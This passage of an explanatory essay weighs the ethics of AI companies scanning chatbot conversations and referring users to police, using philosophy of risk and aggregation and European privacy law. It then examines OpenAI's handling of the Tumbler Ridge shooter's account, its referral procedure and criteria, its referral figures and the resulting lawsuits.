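| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Adopt, to protect whoever would otherwise die | No clear answer, because full information might show either an attacker or a harmless user |
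| Daniels and Hare | No clear preference, because both risks are spread widely | Give the user some extra weight |
| Stefánsson | Little guidance, because almost everyone is already very likely to survive | Little guidance, unless the referral endangers the user's life |
| Suikkanen | Probably adopt, depending on how much risks count | Follow the policy |
| Zameska | Probably adopt, if some deaths are almost certain without it | Open, because the harms are unequal |

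The original ex post view supports the policy too easily. No ordinary mistaken referral is as bad as a death, so the view would also accept a million of them to prevent one more killing. It would set a limit only when the mistaken referrals could themselves be expected to kill someone, for example in a confrontation with armed police. The strongest complaints on each side would then be equal, and Scanlon would let the number of deaths break the tie.

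Frick's answer in the individual case is just as hard to accept. When the company adopts the policy, it already knows that it will refer about 1,000 real, harmless people. Learning which account belongs to one of them does not make the police visit any worse for that person. If learning this were enough to rule out a referral, the company could never prevent the three deaths, although everyone may have had good reason to want it to.

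Looking closely at one user can still reveal facts that should change the decision. The user may be a published crime novelist, which makes an attack less likely, or may live where police often injure people with mental illness, which makes a false alarm more harmful. The company should act on such facts because they change the risks, whether the account is identified or anonymous.

Someone who would rescue the trapped miner can consistently accept this. The miner will die without help, whereas most referred users face a much smaller harm than the people the policy protects. Giving priority to the identified user is more plausible when a referral could endanger the user's life. The case for it is weaker when the possible victim is also identified, as when a man repeatedly threatens a former girlfriend. If a referral would reduce her risk of death by 2 percentage points, Frick's view would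 justify it whenever death is more than 50 times as bad as the police visit.

### Foreseeable harm and bad luck

Endörfer stresses that contractualists who take the ex post view of complaints judge a policy by the outcome it is expected to have, not the one that actually follows. Two companies might have the same users, evidence and threshold, but one has no misses this year, while a user of the other kills three people. An ex post contractualist would judge the two policies alike, because both could be expected to allow the same number of deaths. Someone who thought the second company's policy worse because of the attack would be showing outcome bias.

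A person can therefore believe that the dead had a full claim to protection and still judge the reviewer only by what the reviewer could have known. The claim helps determine where the threshold should have been, and the reviewer may have applied a sound threshold correctly. Likewise, someone who takes the ex ante view can blame a reviewer who ignored an obvious threat, even if nobody was hurt.

It is less clear how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable. Endörfer suggests that a risk of about 1/n to each of n people is enough, and describes the chance that at least one of them suffers the harm as close to certainty. But if the risks are independent, that chance is only about 63 per cent, as in Otsuka's case of the guns. An ex post contractualist who counted the harm in full above this threshold and ignored it below would give far too much importance to a small change in probability.

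The two views also differ on what a company owes people it harms without being at fault. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people like him each face a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can justify only compensation discounted by how unlikely the injury was, and that this would be callous. The ex post view supports compensation for the harm Jeb suffered.

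This objection is strongest when, as in Jeb's case, the people at risk get none of the benefits. Chatbot users could have good reason to demand full compensation in advance. Paying $10,000 for each of 1,000 mistaken referrals would cost 10 cents per user per year, and many people would pay that for insurance against weeks in custody or a lost job. Users who write about violence would have even more reason to want it.

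## Whether many small harms can outweigh a few deaths

Small harms to many people may not add up the way small sums of money do. Ten cents from each of 100 million users comes to $10 million, although nobody would miss the ten cents. Suppose monitoring makes 100 million people slightly uneasy and prevents three deaths a year. Anyone judging whether it is worthwhile must first decide whether the unease counts against the deaths at all.

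Philosophers who accept full aggregation add up every harm, however small. Those who reject aggregation compare the harms to individuals one at a time. Those who accept partial aggregation add harms together only when each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake.

### Adding everything up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts what many people see as the worst consequence of full aggregation, that killing an innocent person would be permissible if it stopped some very large number of minor headaches.

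The argument compares harms in order of severity. It claims that mild headaches for enough people are worse than a sprained ankle for one person, that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up through mutilation to death. If every comparison is correct, enough headaches are worse than a death.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either reject one of the comparisons leading to it or deny that the comparisons together imply it. They could take the first option by saying that one death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but then it would be better for everyone in the universe to suffer severe mutilation than for one person to die. Norcross illustrates the problem with the second option using a runaway trolley that can take one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs,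 the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives a year, yet few people think the government must impose one. Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody can name the people who die because of higher limits. He imagines a disaster that has killed almost everyone in New York City. A governor who then bombed the city without finding out who had survived would act as badly as one who recorded the survivors' names and then had them killed.

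*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a shorter argument. One death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, because about five of them would die. But it is better for all five million to run that risk than for each to have a day-long headache. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

The same reasoning can put a rough figure on unease. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites an estimate of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. A user who would make one extra car trip a year to keep software from scanning their conversations is treating the unease as at least as bad as a 1 in 10 million risk of death. If all 100 million users felt that way, their unease would be at least as bad as ten deaths, and monitoring, which prevents three, would do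 more harm than good. Few people think about dying when they get into a car, so their choices are a poor guide to how they value the risk. But under full aggregation, unease alone could clearly be enough to make monitoring wrong.

One of Norcross's own cases shows why many people resist full aggregation. Fred is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town and hurrying to catch a train when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he stops, he will miss the train. Full aggregation implies that, with enough headaches, he may leave the baby to drown.

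### Comparing people one by one

The standard example against adding up small harms comes from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, who works in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury will not get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end, but he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Scanlon would free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

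The usual reason for comparing people this way is the separateness of persons, the idea that nobody experiences the combined harm. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) traces one version to C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody has a toothache twice as bad. Lewis's further conclusion, that the universe can never contain more suffering than one person can feel, goes too far because it would make an epidemic no worse than its worst single case.

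Non-aggregation also has a problem when the harms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Taurek's case of six swimmers who will drown when the tide rises, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to die, so a lifeguard who compares their complaints one by one should, it seems, toss a coin.

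In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier thinking about such cases mistaken in several respects. He had compared each person's reason with only the strongest single reason on the other side, which ignored everyone else. He now says that equal reasons counterbalance each other. If the choice is between saving one swimmer and saving five, the lone swimmer's reason counterbalances that of one of the five, and nothing counterbalances the reasons of the other four. This argument requires equal harms, so it doesn't show how headaches could counterbalance a death.

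Comparing harms between individuals is still a problem when the harms are nearly equal. In a case based on Derek Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people each suffer it for 100 years minus a day. This method favours sparing the one person, which is very hard to believe.

### Counting only harms that are serious enough

Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended partial aggregation. Voorhoeve calls his version "Aggregate Relevant Claims" in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. A decision-maker compares each claim with the strongest competing claim, discards those that are too weak by comparison, and adds up the rest. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

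Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are too weak to weigh against a death by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine to prevent it, even if the medicine could have saved a stranger's life. Giving it up would be admirable but not required. Someone who would only get a headache may not keep the medicine. Paraplegia is therefore relevant when weighed against death, and a headache is not. Kamm is more cautious and argues that in some contexts even paraplegia is not relevant.

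Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 64 per cent of 532 people agreed that enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, could outweigh a young adult's death. Another 31 per cent said neither could, and only 4 per cent said both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public's views. There is also some evidence from politics. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged when they put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis.

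The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments all the time and nobody protests. Voorhoeve replies that a common cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, so a system that treats colds may be preventing grave harms to a few people.

Another oddity of partial aggregation is that adding an option nobody will choose can change which choice is right. Suppose a hospital can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and should save the fingers. If it had a third option of saving one person from death, losing a finger might be too minor to count, and the hospital should then prevent the paraplegia instead. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise, which can rule out staying at home alone even if the person who made it breaks it to do something more important. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends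 partial aggregation against Patrick Tomlin's charge that it violates plausible consistency requirements.

In one respect, it makes sense for the choice of a monitoring system to depend on the alternatives. If two systems would prevent the same deaths, the company doesn't have to weigh deaths against users' unease, and it should choose the system that causes less unease.

### Which harm goes on the scale

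Suppose that of the 1,000 harmless people the invented company refers each year, 950 get a short police visit and 50 spend weeks in custody or lose their jobs. Suppose also that monitoring stops 5,000 troubled people from confiding in the chatbot, and five of them die because they go without help. The table compares each harm separately with the three deaths that monitoring prevents.

| Harm to users | Adding everything up | Comparing one by one | Partial aggregation |
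|---|---|---|---|
| Mild unease for 100 million | Outweighs the deaths if a death is less than 33 million times as bad | Never outweighs a death | Does not count |
| A stranger reads the conversations of 100,000 | Outweighs them if a death is less than 33,000 times as bad | Never outweighs a death | Mostly does not count |
| Short police visits for 950 | Outweighs them if a death is less than about 320 times as bad | Never outweighs a death | Probably does not count |
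| Custody or lost jobs for 50 | Outweighs them if a death is less than about 17 times as bad | Never outweighs a death | Arguably counts |
| Five deaths among people who stayed silent | Outweighs them | Outweighs them if equal claims counterbalance | Outweighs them |

Most people would say that someone should put up with mild unease, or even a frightening visit from the police, to save a stranger's life, but they might not say the same about weeks in custody. A supporter of partial aggregation therefore cannot use the average harm of a false alarm, as the decision rule for referrals does, because the average could be low even if 50 of the harms were serious enough to count.

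Voorhoeve's test may also be too strict here. He applies it to people with naturally caused harms that a health service could treat, whereas the company itself brings the police to a harmless user's door. Many people think that causing a harm needs a better justification than failing to prevent one.

The period over which harms are counted also matters, because even opponents of aggregation add up harms to the same person. A year of unease about one chatbot may be too slight to count, but a lifetime of having every service scan everything a person writes might be serious enough.

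### When everyone faces only a tiny risk

In the table, the three deaths are certain. But when the company adopts its policy, each member of the public faces only a tiny risk of death. If a person's claim to protection weakens in proportion to that risk, each claim is as trivial as the unease. The unease then counts, and partial aggregation gives the same answer as adding everything up.

Supporters of partial aggregation therefore need to say how strong a claim against a small risk is. Francis assumes that partial aggregation is right and argues that neither the ex ante nor the ex post view of claims is adequate. In his main example, there is a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, while 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the risk or save the Texans. Removing the risk would save 800 lives on average, and Francis thinks the rescuer should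 do so, but the most common versions of both views favour saving the Texans.

His objection to the ex ante view uses a lottery that will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will certainly die otherwise. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000, so the ex ante view implies that their claims don't count and the rescuer should save Ted. Frick would let other moral reasons override the view here. Francis replies that these reasons would have to explain why deaths add up and headaches don't, and that a theory able to explain this would no longer need the ex ante view.

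Francis argues against the ex post view by imagining 99 million people who each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets. If someone's ticket is drawn, that person dies. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Somebody will almost certainly die in the lottery, so on the ex post view the broken fingers do not count.

Suppose that only one man, Bill, holds a ticket. His risk of death is one in 100 million, and preventing the broken fingers instead would clearly be permissible. People drive friends with broken fingers to hospital even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. If his claim can exclude the broken fingers from consideration only when millions of others also hold tickets, the ex post view is combining people's claims, which partial aggregation was supposed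 to avoid when deciding which harms count.

Francis's solution is to let the worst that could happen to someone determine whether their claim counts. Their expected loss, which is the harm weighted by its probability, determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can exclude weaker claims. A small risk of death therefore always counts against a certain death, but it cannot exclude someone's claim to be spared a broken finger.

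This gives a reasonable answer about individual referrals. The user's claim and the public's tiny risks both count, so the company should refer a user whenever doing so lowers the total expected harm, something Frick's view forbade.

The view is more controversial when applied to scanning. The risk to each member of the public is too small to stop the users' unease from counting, so enough unease could outweigh three deaths. Francis accepts similar results and defends them with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should give them up. The case for giving them up would be stronger if making them leaked a chemical that was certain to kill a few known people with a rare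 allergy.

Joe Horton finds it bizarre to trade an unknown person's life for enough trivial benefits but refuse to trade a known person's life for any number of them. Francis's defence relies on the principle that whether a claim counts can't depend on how many other people share it. He concedes that people may reject this principle if they are more confident that migraines can never outweigh a statistical death. They would then need another explanation of what is wrong with full aggregation.

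### What adding up discomfort leaves out

Many defenders of privacy would say that adding up users' unease is the wrong way to measure the harm. If unease were the only harm, a company could remove it by monitoring everyone in secret, but most people would think the secrecy made matters worse.

One explanation is that people have a right to privacy, whether or not a breach upsets them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over policies that would merely increase general welfare. Scanlon's recent paper suggests why people might want such protection. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but give White many more. White has more at stake, but few people think Grey must agree. Scanlon says the comparison should be between ways of living together. People have reason to want secure possession of their organs,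 and without it White could lose the new organ to the next patient with a greater need.

Private conversation may have a similar value. Users want to count on privacy, and they can't if the company may read a conversation whenever the expected benefit exceeds their discomfort. They lose that security even in years when the company reads no conversations.

Other losses fall on society as a whole. Economists call something a public good if everyone can share it and nobody can easily be excluded, as with clean air. Free discussion is partly like this, because when people who feel watched stop writing, readers who have never felt watched lose something too. In a 1983 ruling on the census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away. It said this harms the common good as well as the individual, because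 democracy depends on citizens who are able to take part.

Limits on state power are another shared benefit. A system that finds potential attackers today could help a later government find its critics. The danger is better described as a small risk of grave harm than as a mild harm to everyone. On Francis's view, the possibility of wrongful imprisonment would make a person's claim to avoid this risk serious enough to be weighed against deaths, though nobody can estimate how likely such imprisonment is with much confidence.

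Fear of attacks can keep people away from schools, shops and political meetings, so an institution that counts the social value of privacy should also count the social value of security.

### How courts limit rights

Calling privacy a right doesn't settle the matter either, because most legal systems allow some limits on it. The European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with private life when it is necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as preventing crime. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere judge such limits by a test of proportionality, which usually has four steps:

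1. **Legitimate aim:** The measure must serve a sufficiently important purpose. Preventing attacks easily qualifies.
2. **Suitability:** The measure must help to achieve that purpose. Monitoring would fail if referrals never prevented an attack.
3. **Necessity:** No less intrusive measure would work as well. A company that could prevent as many attacks without storing harmless conversations should not store them.
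4. **Balance:** The benefit must be large enough to justify the remaining intrusion.

A court can reject a measure at any of the first three steps without deciding how many people's unease would outweigh one death. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. The judges accepted that the law served a legitimate aim and could help achieve it, but found that it went further than strictly necessary. They stressed that it affected practically the entire European population, including people with no link to serious crime, and that it could make people feel constantly watched.

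If monitoring passes those steps, the fourth requires a court to weigh its benefit against the intrusion. The test does not specify whether mild harms to millions of people add up, so two judges could apply it correctly and still disagree for the same reasons as Norcross and Voorhoeve.

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction of a right must respect the essence of that right, and no benefit can override this limit. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. That ruling concerned governments, so it does not directly forbid a company to scan its own service and report a few users to the authorities. A law that gave the police access to every conversation would be much harder to defend, however many attacks it prevented.

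## OpenAI's threshold for telling police and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that is free to scan its own service still has to decide which users to report. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not tell the police.

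### Three versions of the June 2025 decision

OpenAI told the news agency AP (2026) that it refers a user to police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning in this case. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave Canada's AI minister the same explanation in a letter, and said it was based on what the company could see at the time.

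The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) adds details from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the scenarios as a possible sign of real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause them and their families.

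People suing OpenAI make a stronger claim, which no court has tested. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), they allege that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders declined.

The newspaper reported that a few of a dozen employees disagreed with the outcome, which would make this an ordinary hard case. The lawsuits allege that the trained reviewers concluded that the user met the threshold and leaders overruled them. If so, OpenAI may have failed to apply its own rule.

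### The attack and what emerged afterwards

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and young brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and died there from what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury. At least 25 other people were hurt.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) when it learned of the attack. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it shared that account with the police too. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return. The system had not led the company to her second account before the attack.

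Other signs came to light within days. The attacker had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. According to The Wall Street Journal, local police had already gone to her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

The public learned little about the conversations until September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* published an article by Mark Follman, who had read large parts of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman found long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

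Much of this cannot count for or against the decision in June 2025, because OpenAI had no access to police records and the attacker used the second account only after OpenAI had closed the first. Follman's description of the fantasies covers both accounts together, so readers could easily assume the reviewers had seen messages that the attacker had not yet written.

### From automated flag to police report

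OpenAI set out its full procedure in April 2026. A case can pass through four stages:

1. **Detection:** Software looks for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and language models that reason about a conversation.
2. **Review:** A trained employee reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The employee can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and tries to find and close the user's other accounts.
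3. **Investigation:** Staff assess the overall risk in a few cases, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones.
4. **Referral:** OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The public argument about Tumbler Ridge has mostly concerned the last stage, because employees debated whether to refer the first account to police. Software may never have flagged the second account at the first stage, in which case no reviewer could have applied a referral threshold to it, however low.

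A shortage of reviewers can also cause OpenAI to miss a threat. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If a reviewer opens a conversation a week after the user acted on a threat in it, the company has missed that case, even though nobody decided that the evidence was too weak. Loosening the criteria for calling the police would not help, and could lengthen the delay by sending investigators more cases.

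### How the criteria changed

OpenAI had told the public about its reviews in August 2025, two months after it closed the attacker's first account. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that examines the conversations of users who are planning to harm others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported that a reviewer who thought someone posed an imminent threat to others could refer them to the police.

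In a letter of 26 February 2026, 16 days after the attack, O'Leary described a looser version of this test, which does not require a user to mention a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under this version OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact point, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems.

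In the April post, OpenAI kept the flexible criteria and the words "imminent and credible", but wrote "harm to others" where it had earlier said "serious physical harm to others". That may only be shorter wording, but a reviewer could read it as a lower threshold. Either way, the result for one account changed from "do not refer" to "refer" while the central phrase of the test stayed the same.

OpenAI probably began at least part of the work on loosening its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". If that was before the attack, the change was not purely a response to the deaths, unlike the changes in child protection after Baby P. The experts' advice would then be better evidence against the old threshold, because they gave it without knowing what this user would do.

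If OpenAI broadened its criteria before February, it could also be criticized unless it reviewed the most worrying cases it had closed under the old ones. Such a review might have led it to refer the attacker in time. OpenAI has not said whether it reviewed old cases, or exactly when the new criteria took effect.

Whoever concluded that OpenAI would refer the account today knew about eight deaths, and that knowledge could have made the messages look more alarming. The conclusion also concerns only one account. Today's criteria would presumably catch other accounts that OpenAI closed in 2025, and counting them would show how much lower the threshold now is.

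OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026, in a post that its *Safety* news page lists as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

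These milder responses need less evidence than a referral, but they may prevent less harm. Closing the attacker's first account did not stop her from using ChatGPT, and ending a conversation could leave the company with less evidence about someone who is becoming more dangerous.

### How many people OpenAI refers

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September, according to the October post. If that quarter was typical, the company makes a little over 800 a year. O'Leary put the number of users in the hundreds of millions. With 200 million users, 800 referrals a year would be four per million, and with more users the rate would be lower. The invented company in the earlier examples refers ten per million, so OpenAI seems to refer less often, though nobody outside OpenAI can compare the quality of the evidence.

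OpenAI publishes exact counts of some other disclosures. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. OpenAI makes only about two referrals a day over violence.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it closes. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, so unless OpenAI adds older figures, it will not show how many people the company referred before loosening its criteria.

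### What an ex ante judgment needs

To judge the June 2025 decision by the information available then, outsiders would need four things that OpenAI and the police have not made public:

- **How many similar accounts OpenAI flagged.** A user who describes gun violence for several days could be one of 50 such users in a year or one of 50,000. The probability that any one of them will attack depends heavily on which it is.
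- **How many of those users it referred.** If OpenAI had referred most users whose messages were equally alarming, leaving this one out looks like a mistake in applying the threshold. If it had referred none of them, its staff were at least consistent.
- **How many proved harmless.** OpenAI loses sight of most users when it closes their accounts, so it may not know either. Police records could supply part of the answer for those it referred.
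- **What the police could have done.** This depends on when officers removed the guns, whether the attacker could get hold of guns in June 2025, and what Canadian law would have allowed them to do with a report from ChatGPT.

The first and last of these matter most to the decision rule. Suppose exactly one person in a group of equally alarming users will commit a mass attack. Referring the whole group does more good than harm if the group is small enough. The table shows the largest group for which this holds, using several invented values.

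| How many times worse an attack is than a false alarm | Referral prevents 5% of attacks | Referral prevents 20% | Referral prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 50 users | about 200 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | about 500 users | about 2,000 | about 5,000 |

The larger ratio is less extreme than it may seem, because the attack killed eight people and injured at least 25. Someone who thinks one death is as bad as 1,000 false alarms would put the ratio for this attack at 8,000 before counting the injured.

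The same test applies to OpenAI's current rate of referral. Suppose one of the roughly 800 people it now refers each year would otherwise commit an attack like this one, and a referral has a 20 per cent chance of preventing it. Referring all 800 is then worthwhile if the attack is at least as bad as 4,000 false alarms, or 500 for each death. Many people would accept that ratio. Referrals that prevent other crimes would strengthen the case. But nobody knows whether the 800 include such an attacker, and a calculation for the whole group does not show whether the weakest cases are worth referring.

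### The case that OpenAI should have told the police

The best argument against OpenAI's decision uses only what the company knew in June 2025. The user had written about gun violence for days, the software had flagged the account, the company had considered it serious enough to ban, and about a dozen people had discussed whether to call the police. Each of these steps should have ruled out many harmless users, so an attack was presumably far more likely than for a typical flagged account. Some employees thought so at the time, before the outcome could influence them.

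The requirement that a risk be imminent was also poorly suited to OpenAI's decision to close the account. Waiting for imminent danger makes sense for someone who can keep watching, such as a therapist who sees a patient every week and can act when the threats become more definite. OpenAI decided that it had not yet seen enough to tell police, but once it closed the account, it could learn more only if the user came back and its systems recognised her.

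The attack took place about eight months later, so the danger in June was not imminent in any ordinary sense. Staff could have applied the test perfectly and still not reported a future killer to the police, which suggests that the threshold itself was at fault.

Finally, the police could have combined OpenAI's information with their own. Officers had already taken guns out of the house, so messages that looked to OpenAI like an unknown person's violent fantasies might have given the police a reason to check whether any guns were there now. OpenAI did not know about the guns, but it knew that police generally hold records a chatbot company cannot see. If officers can check those records first and drop a weak report without visiting anyone, false alarms do less harm on average, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

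### The case that the decision was defensible

OpenAI's defenders can argue first that violent writing is common among people who never hurt anyone. The published reports about June 2025 describe scenarios, and none mentions a named target or a date. A company with hundreds of millions of users must see a lot of dark fiction, anger and despair. Without a count of similar user accounts, we can't rule out that even one "far more alarming than most" had a probability of attack well below one in a thousand.

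How much weight OpenAI should have given the employees who urged a referral depends on how often staff gave similar warnings about other users. Those employees look prescient now, but if some staff argued for a referral in 300 cases that year and the other 299 users harmed no one, such a warning was weak evidence of danger. One would also expect reviewers to disagree about cases near any threshold. Referring a user whenever a few of a dozen reviewers were worried would set a much lower threshold than the one OpenAI had adopted.

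A report from OpenAI to the police might not have prevented the attack. Officers had already met the attacker, knew about her mental health and had once removed guns. They had better evidence than a chatbot company could offer, and another report might have led only to another visit. If she had posed no threat, a report could also have harmed her, since encounters with armed police can go badly for people in a mental-health crisis.

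One can also argue for following a written test even when the result is uncomfortable. Users have more protection from arbitrary reports if employees must find credible and imminent planning than if leaders may make exceptions whenever a conversation frightens them. This argument is persuasive only if the test was reasonable.

On the public evidence, the criticism of the test is stronger than the criticism of the people who applied it. A company that bans a user and then stops watching needs a way to act on serious danger that is not yet immediate. It is less certain that a better test would have led to a referral in this case, because that depends on how many other users looked just as dangerous. The failure to find the second account may be easier to criticise, because OpenAI had already decided that this person should not use ChatGPT, and closing another of her accounts would not have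 put any harmless user at risk of a police visit. But a fair judgment requires knowing how hard it was to link the two accounts.

### The lawsuits

Families began suing OpenAI in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries of their children (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). On 21 September the province of British Columbia also sued, over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The local school board joined the province's suit.

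Sharma counted 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the federal court for the Northern District of California by 22 September: seven family suits from April, thirty more from 2 September, and the province's suit. The province is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and four OpenAI entities. By that date, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of the cases. It says it will do so in the appropriate forum, which it considers to be British Columbia.

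The province wants to recover public costs, including those of policing, health care, support for victims, and demolishing and replacing the school. It has not named a sum. The harm of an attack includes these costs as well as deaths and injuries, although people don't usually picture the taxpayers who pay for a new school as victims.

Its eight legal claims have the same headings, in the same order, as the first eight in a suit by the teaching assistant's family. The three below relate most directly to the threshold.

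| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | What they still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | OpenAI knew of a credible risk and did not report it | That an AI company has such a duty |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly | That the authorities or the public relied on it |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse | That the law treats a chatbot as something a company can entrust to a user |

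The first claim is based on the duty to protect that *Tarasoff* placed on therapists. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. The strongest similarity is that a therapist or a chatbot company may be the only one to hear a threat. But a therapist knows the patient, has professional standards to follow, and in *Tarasoff* could have worked out who was in danger. OpenAI had an account, some messages and, as far as is publicly known, no identifiable victim.

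Even if the court recognises a duty, the plaintiffs will have to prove causation, which in American civil courts usually means showing that the defendant's care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The decision rule is less demanding, since it can justify a referral that will probably fail. A court could therefore find that OpenAI should have called the police and still reject the claim because the call would probably not have prevented the shooting. The attacker's history with the police makes this a real possibility.

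The plaintiffs' argument for the first claim could also discourage companies from monitoring users. It depends on OpenAI having flagged the account, read the messages and debated them, and a company that never looked would have no such record. If courts impose a duty only on companies that know of a threat, monitoring becomes legally riskier than not monitoring. Courts could avoid this by also expecting companies to look for serious threats, but they would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, given the burden on users who pose no threat.

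The suits may still produce better evidence than anyone has now. The province says it will amend its complaint once it has the chat logs. Records from June 2025 could show what reviewers wrote before the attack, and would be more reliable than what people remember after it. The plaintiffs or OpenAI would also have to produce the records of comparable users who hurt nobody to show whether this account stood out.

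### The people OpenAI has reported

In its October post, OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support. According to Rijo, one was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other was about the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody.

OpenAI linked to a report from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so some details may have changed in the retelling. If its dates are right, the authorities detained the 36-year-old farmer around 20 June and released him on 13 August. In that case, OpenAI must have passed on his messages before he was detained, so his case cannot be one of the 200 or more referrals the company made between July and September.

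The case also doesn't establish that a referral disrupted a plot, because the man denies guilt and Rijo mentions no conviction. His lawyer says investigators never received ChatGPT's half of the conversation, which could help show whether he was making a plan, inventing a story or responding to something the chatbot had written.

The information went through the FBI and Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Each extra step takes time, which could make a referral useless when the danger is real, and officials further along may know less about how uncertain the original reviewers were. The direct contact point that OpenAI promised Canada would help with both problems if the company includes its doubts when it sends the messages.

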